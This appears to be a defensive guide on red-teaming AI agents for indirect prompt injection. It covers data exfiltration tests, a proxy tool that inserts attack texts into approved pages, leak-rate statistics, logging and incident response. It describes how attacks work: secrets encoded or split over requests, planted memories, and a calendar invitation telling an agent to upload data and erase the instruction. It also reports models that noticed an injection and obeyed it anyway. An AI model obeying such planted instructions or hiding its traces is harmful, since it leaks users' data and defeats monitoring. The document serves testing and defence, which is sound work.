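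Using a new secret for each run lets testers trace a late request to the run it came from. The secret should look like a real value, because a model may treat one called `TEST_SECRET` differently. The clean page shows which requests the task normally needs and whether a safeguard has made the summary worse.

A tester can't tell from the displayed answer alone whether an attack succeeded. In the Silent Egress experiment, the answer looked normal in nearly all the successful attacks. Khodayari and colleagues saw six runs in which a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, so a tester who treated a warning as a successful defense would have wrongly passed all six.

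An attack can encode the mark, split it over several requests, or spell it out through the choice of addresses requested. The tester wrote the attack, so they know what to look for and can reassemble the mark. Requests to the attacker's server that don't contain the mark are worth counting separately, because the next attempt might carry the secret. Requests that an egress control blocked are also worth counting separately, because the model still followed the attack's instructions.

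Some test runs should continue for several turns, because some attacks take longer than one exchange, such as the 2023 attack on Bing Chat, which took effect only after two turns. A planted memory may do nothing until the next conversation, so other runs should include a second conversation before the tester deletes the memory. The tester should also open the answer in the phone app, since image checks have been missing there before.

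A marked secret detects only leaks. To detect a false summary, a wrong booking or a deleted file, testers have to compare the answer and the account with what the user asked for.

### Testing on approved domains

An agent that may visit only approved domains can't open a hostile page on the tester's own site. Adding that site to the allow-list would change the system under test. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *IPI-proxy*, describe an open-source tool that avoids the problem by changing approved pages on their way to the agent:

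1. The agent requests a page on an approved domain, and its traffic passes through the proxy.
2. The proxy forwards the request unchanged, and the site returns its normal page.
3. The proxy checks that the address is part of the test, that the response is HTML, and that the session hasn't reached its limit of injections.
4. It picks one of 820 attack texts taken from six published benchmarks.
5. It wraps the text as an HTML comment, an invisible element or a paragraph of ordinary prose, and inserts it at one of six places in the page.
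6. The agent receives the altered page. If it then contacts a separate tracking server, the tracker logs the request.

The test imitates an attacker who can write on a trusted site, for example in a comment or a wiki page. The real site never changes, so other visitors are unaffected. The 820 texts, three wrappings and six places give 14,760 combinations, and the tester can change the text, the wrapping or the place while keeping the other two fixed.

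The paper describes the tool's design but does not report results for any agent. The tool's attack texts are public, so developers may have trained their models to resist them. Many of the texts from one benchmark were written to be typed directly into a chat. Testers should therefore add their own texts. The method also requires control over the agent's network connection, which a customer of a hosted assistant doesn't have.

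The tracker counts any request it receives as a successful theft, even if the request contains no private data. The tester can fix this by planting a marked secret in the private data and counting only requests that contain it. The tracker can also miss thefts if the system has a strict allow-list, which blocks requests to the tracker's address but may still let data leak through an approved site. To test that route, the tester can set up a form or an upload account on the approved site and look for the marked secret there.

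If a run produces no leak, the model may have resisted the injection, or the software may have removed it before the model could read it. The tester should save the exact text that entered the context window to distinguish the two, since a run in which the software removed the injection doesn't test the model's resistance.

### What 300 attempts without a leak can show

Suppose each attempt leaks with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no leak in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

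*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

| Attempts without a leak | 95% upper limit | Leaks this allows in 100,000 hostile exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 10 |

If 300 attempts produce no leaks, the true leak rate might be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 1%. At 1%, a product that processed 100,000 hostile pages would leak about 1,000 times. A single leak in the 300 attempts would raise the upper limit on the rate from about 1% to about 1.6%.

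Comparing two versions of a product takes far more runs. A vendor would need about 4,700 runs on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the leak rate from 1% to 0.5%. The comparison takes fewer runs with harder attacks, where the leak rates are higher.

The formula requires independent attempts, and 300 test runs are rarely independent. If a tester writes ten attacks and runs each 30 times, the result depends mostly on the ten wordings. Rahman and Kim found that success rates for paraphrases of one attack ranged from 0% to 100%. If all ten wordings fail, the upper limit on the share of similar wordings that would work is 26%, and repeating the same ten does not lower it.

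Even that limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, because it assumes that the tester drew them at random from those the system will face. Attackers instead choose wordings that work. A rate measured on last year's injections does not reliably predict the success rate of a new kind, or of the same injections after a change to the model, the system prompt or the tools. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from, which is a good reason to repeat the tests after every such change.

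An attacker who retries also changes the figure. With *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. An attacker who adapts does better, since each failure helps to improve the next attempt. Willison describes Google's automated methods for finding injections that work, one of which adds random tokens to an attack and checks whether its score rises or falls. He argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is effectively worthless against someone who keeps looking for the other 1%. He is right about an attacker who can test a copy of the product in private, but too harsh if the attacker gets only one try or the vendor notices the failures. The vendor's tests should therefore include a person or program that revises the attack after each failure.

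### What to log

Tests cover the attacks the vendor thought of, and monitoring may reveal others. For each request, the software should record the address, where the address came from, which tool used it and what the egress control decided. One entry from the hotel task might look like this:

```
task:        compare conference hotels
tool:        page fetch
address:     https://pics.example/7/k
came from:   link on hotels.example/compare
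decision:    allowed
time:        09:14:07 UTC
```

The vendor also needs the text the model read, any change to its memory, and the versions of the model and system prompt. The log has to be stored where the agent can't access it. One of the calendar invitations Proofpoint obtained told the agent to upload data and then delete the instruction, which would leave no evidence of the attack in the calendar.

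No single signal proves an attack:

| Signal | What it may show | Harmless explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domain the product has never contacted | A server set up to collect data | Research often leads to new sites | The domain's age, and who supplied the address |
| Many short requests to one site | A secret spelled out one character at a time | A manual with many pages | Whether the order of addresses matches private text |
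| A request unrelated to the task | An instruction from someone other than the user | An indirect but useful search | What the model had read just before |
| A write to memory | A planted note | The user asked the assistant to remember something | Whether a fetched page was in the context |

The first signal is useful for an agent that works with four company services, but nearly useless for one that researches hotels. Deciding whether a request fits the task takes judgement, and if a model makes that decision, the hostile page may influence that model too. The monitoring model should therefore receive the user's request and the outgoing addresses, but not the page.

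Signals are more useful in combination. If 1% of 100,000 daily sessions contacted a new domain, that signal alone would produce 1,000 alerts a day for reviewers. They could start with the sessions in which the new address came from a fetched page and the model had private mail in its context. Requests to unfamiliar servers aren't always attempts to steal data. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections that were traps, some of which tell an AI visitor to contact an outside address so that the site's owner can identify the visitor.

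Marked secrets are also useful after a system is released. A company can leave a fake access key in a mailbox or folder where nobody has a reason to use it. If the key appears in an outgoing request, or somebody tries to log in with it, something has gone wrong. This method produces few false alarms but misses any attack that takes only real data.

The log itself is a risk, since it may contain the data an attacker tried to steal. Removing private text from the addresses would make the log safer to keep, but investigators could no longer tell what had leaked. Keeping the full log for only a short time and restricting access to it is a reasonable compromise.

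### Responding to a confirmed leak

To confirm a suspected leak, the vendor can replay the saved page in a test account that contains a marked secret. One replay isn't enough, because an attack that works 10% of the time needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The vendor should cut off the route without waiting for the result, particularly if the log already shows private data leaving.

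Blocking the attacker's domain stops a data leak only until the attacker registers another. Turning off the tool or feature that sent the data is safer, and Superhuman did this before it had a fix, but every user loses the feature in the meantime. The vendor should first save the attacker's page and the logs, because the attacker may take the page down.

Every password, access key and private download link that the model could read during the session needs to be replaced, not only those visible in the requests, because an encoded or split secret is easy to overlook. Letters and customer records can't be replaced, so the vendor has to tell the people concerned what may have leaked.

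To delete planted memory, the vendor should review every note saved after the model first read the hostile text, along with any skills built from that session. It must also remove the source of that text. Proofpoint found that a malicious invitation can enter a calendar before the user accepts it, so an assistant whose memory has been cleaned could read the invitation the next morning and save the same note again.

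The vendor should hold back from training every conversation in which the assistant read the page, including those of users who lost no data. It can find these conversations by the saved page's address and hash, and can search for the page's distinctive wording to catch any altered copies.

**The vendor should add the case to its tests.** It should replace the real data with a marked secret, then run the attack on both the old version of the assistant and the repaired one. If the old version no longer leaks the secret, the test has failed to reproduce the attack and can't show that the repair works. The test set should also include several paraphrases of the attack, and a clean copy of the page to check that the repaired assistant can still read hotel pages.
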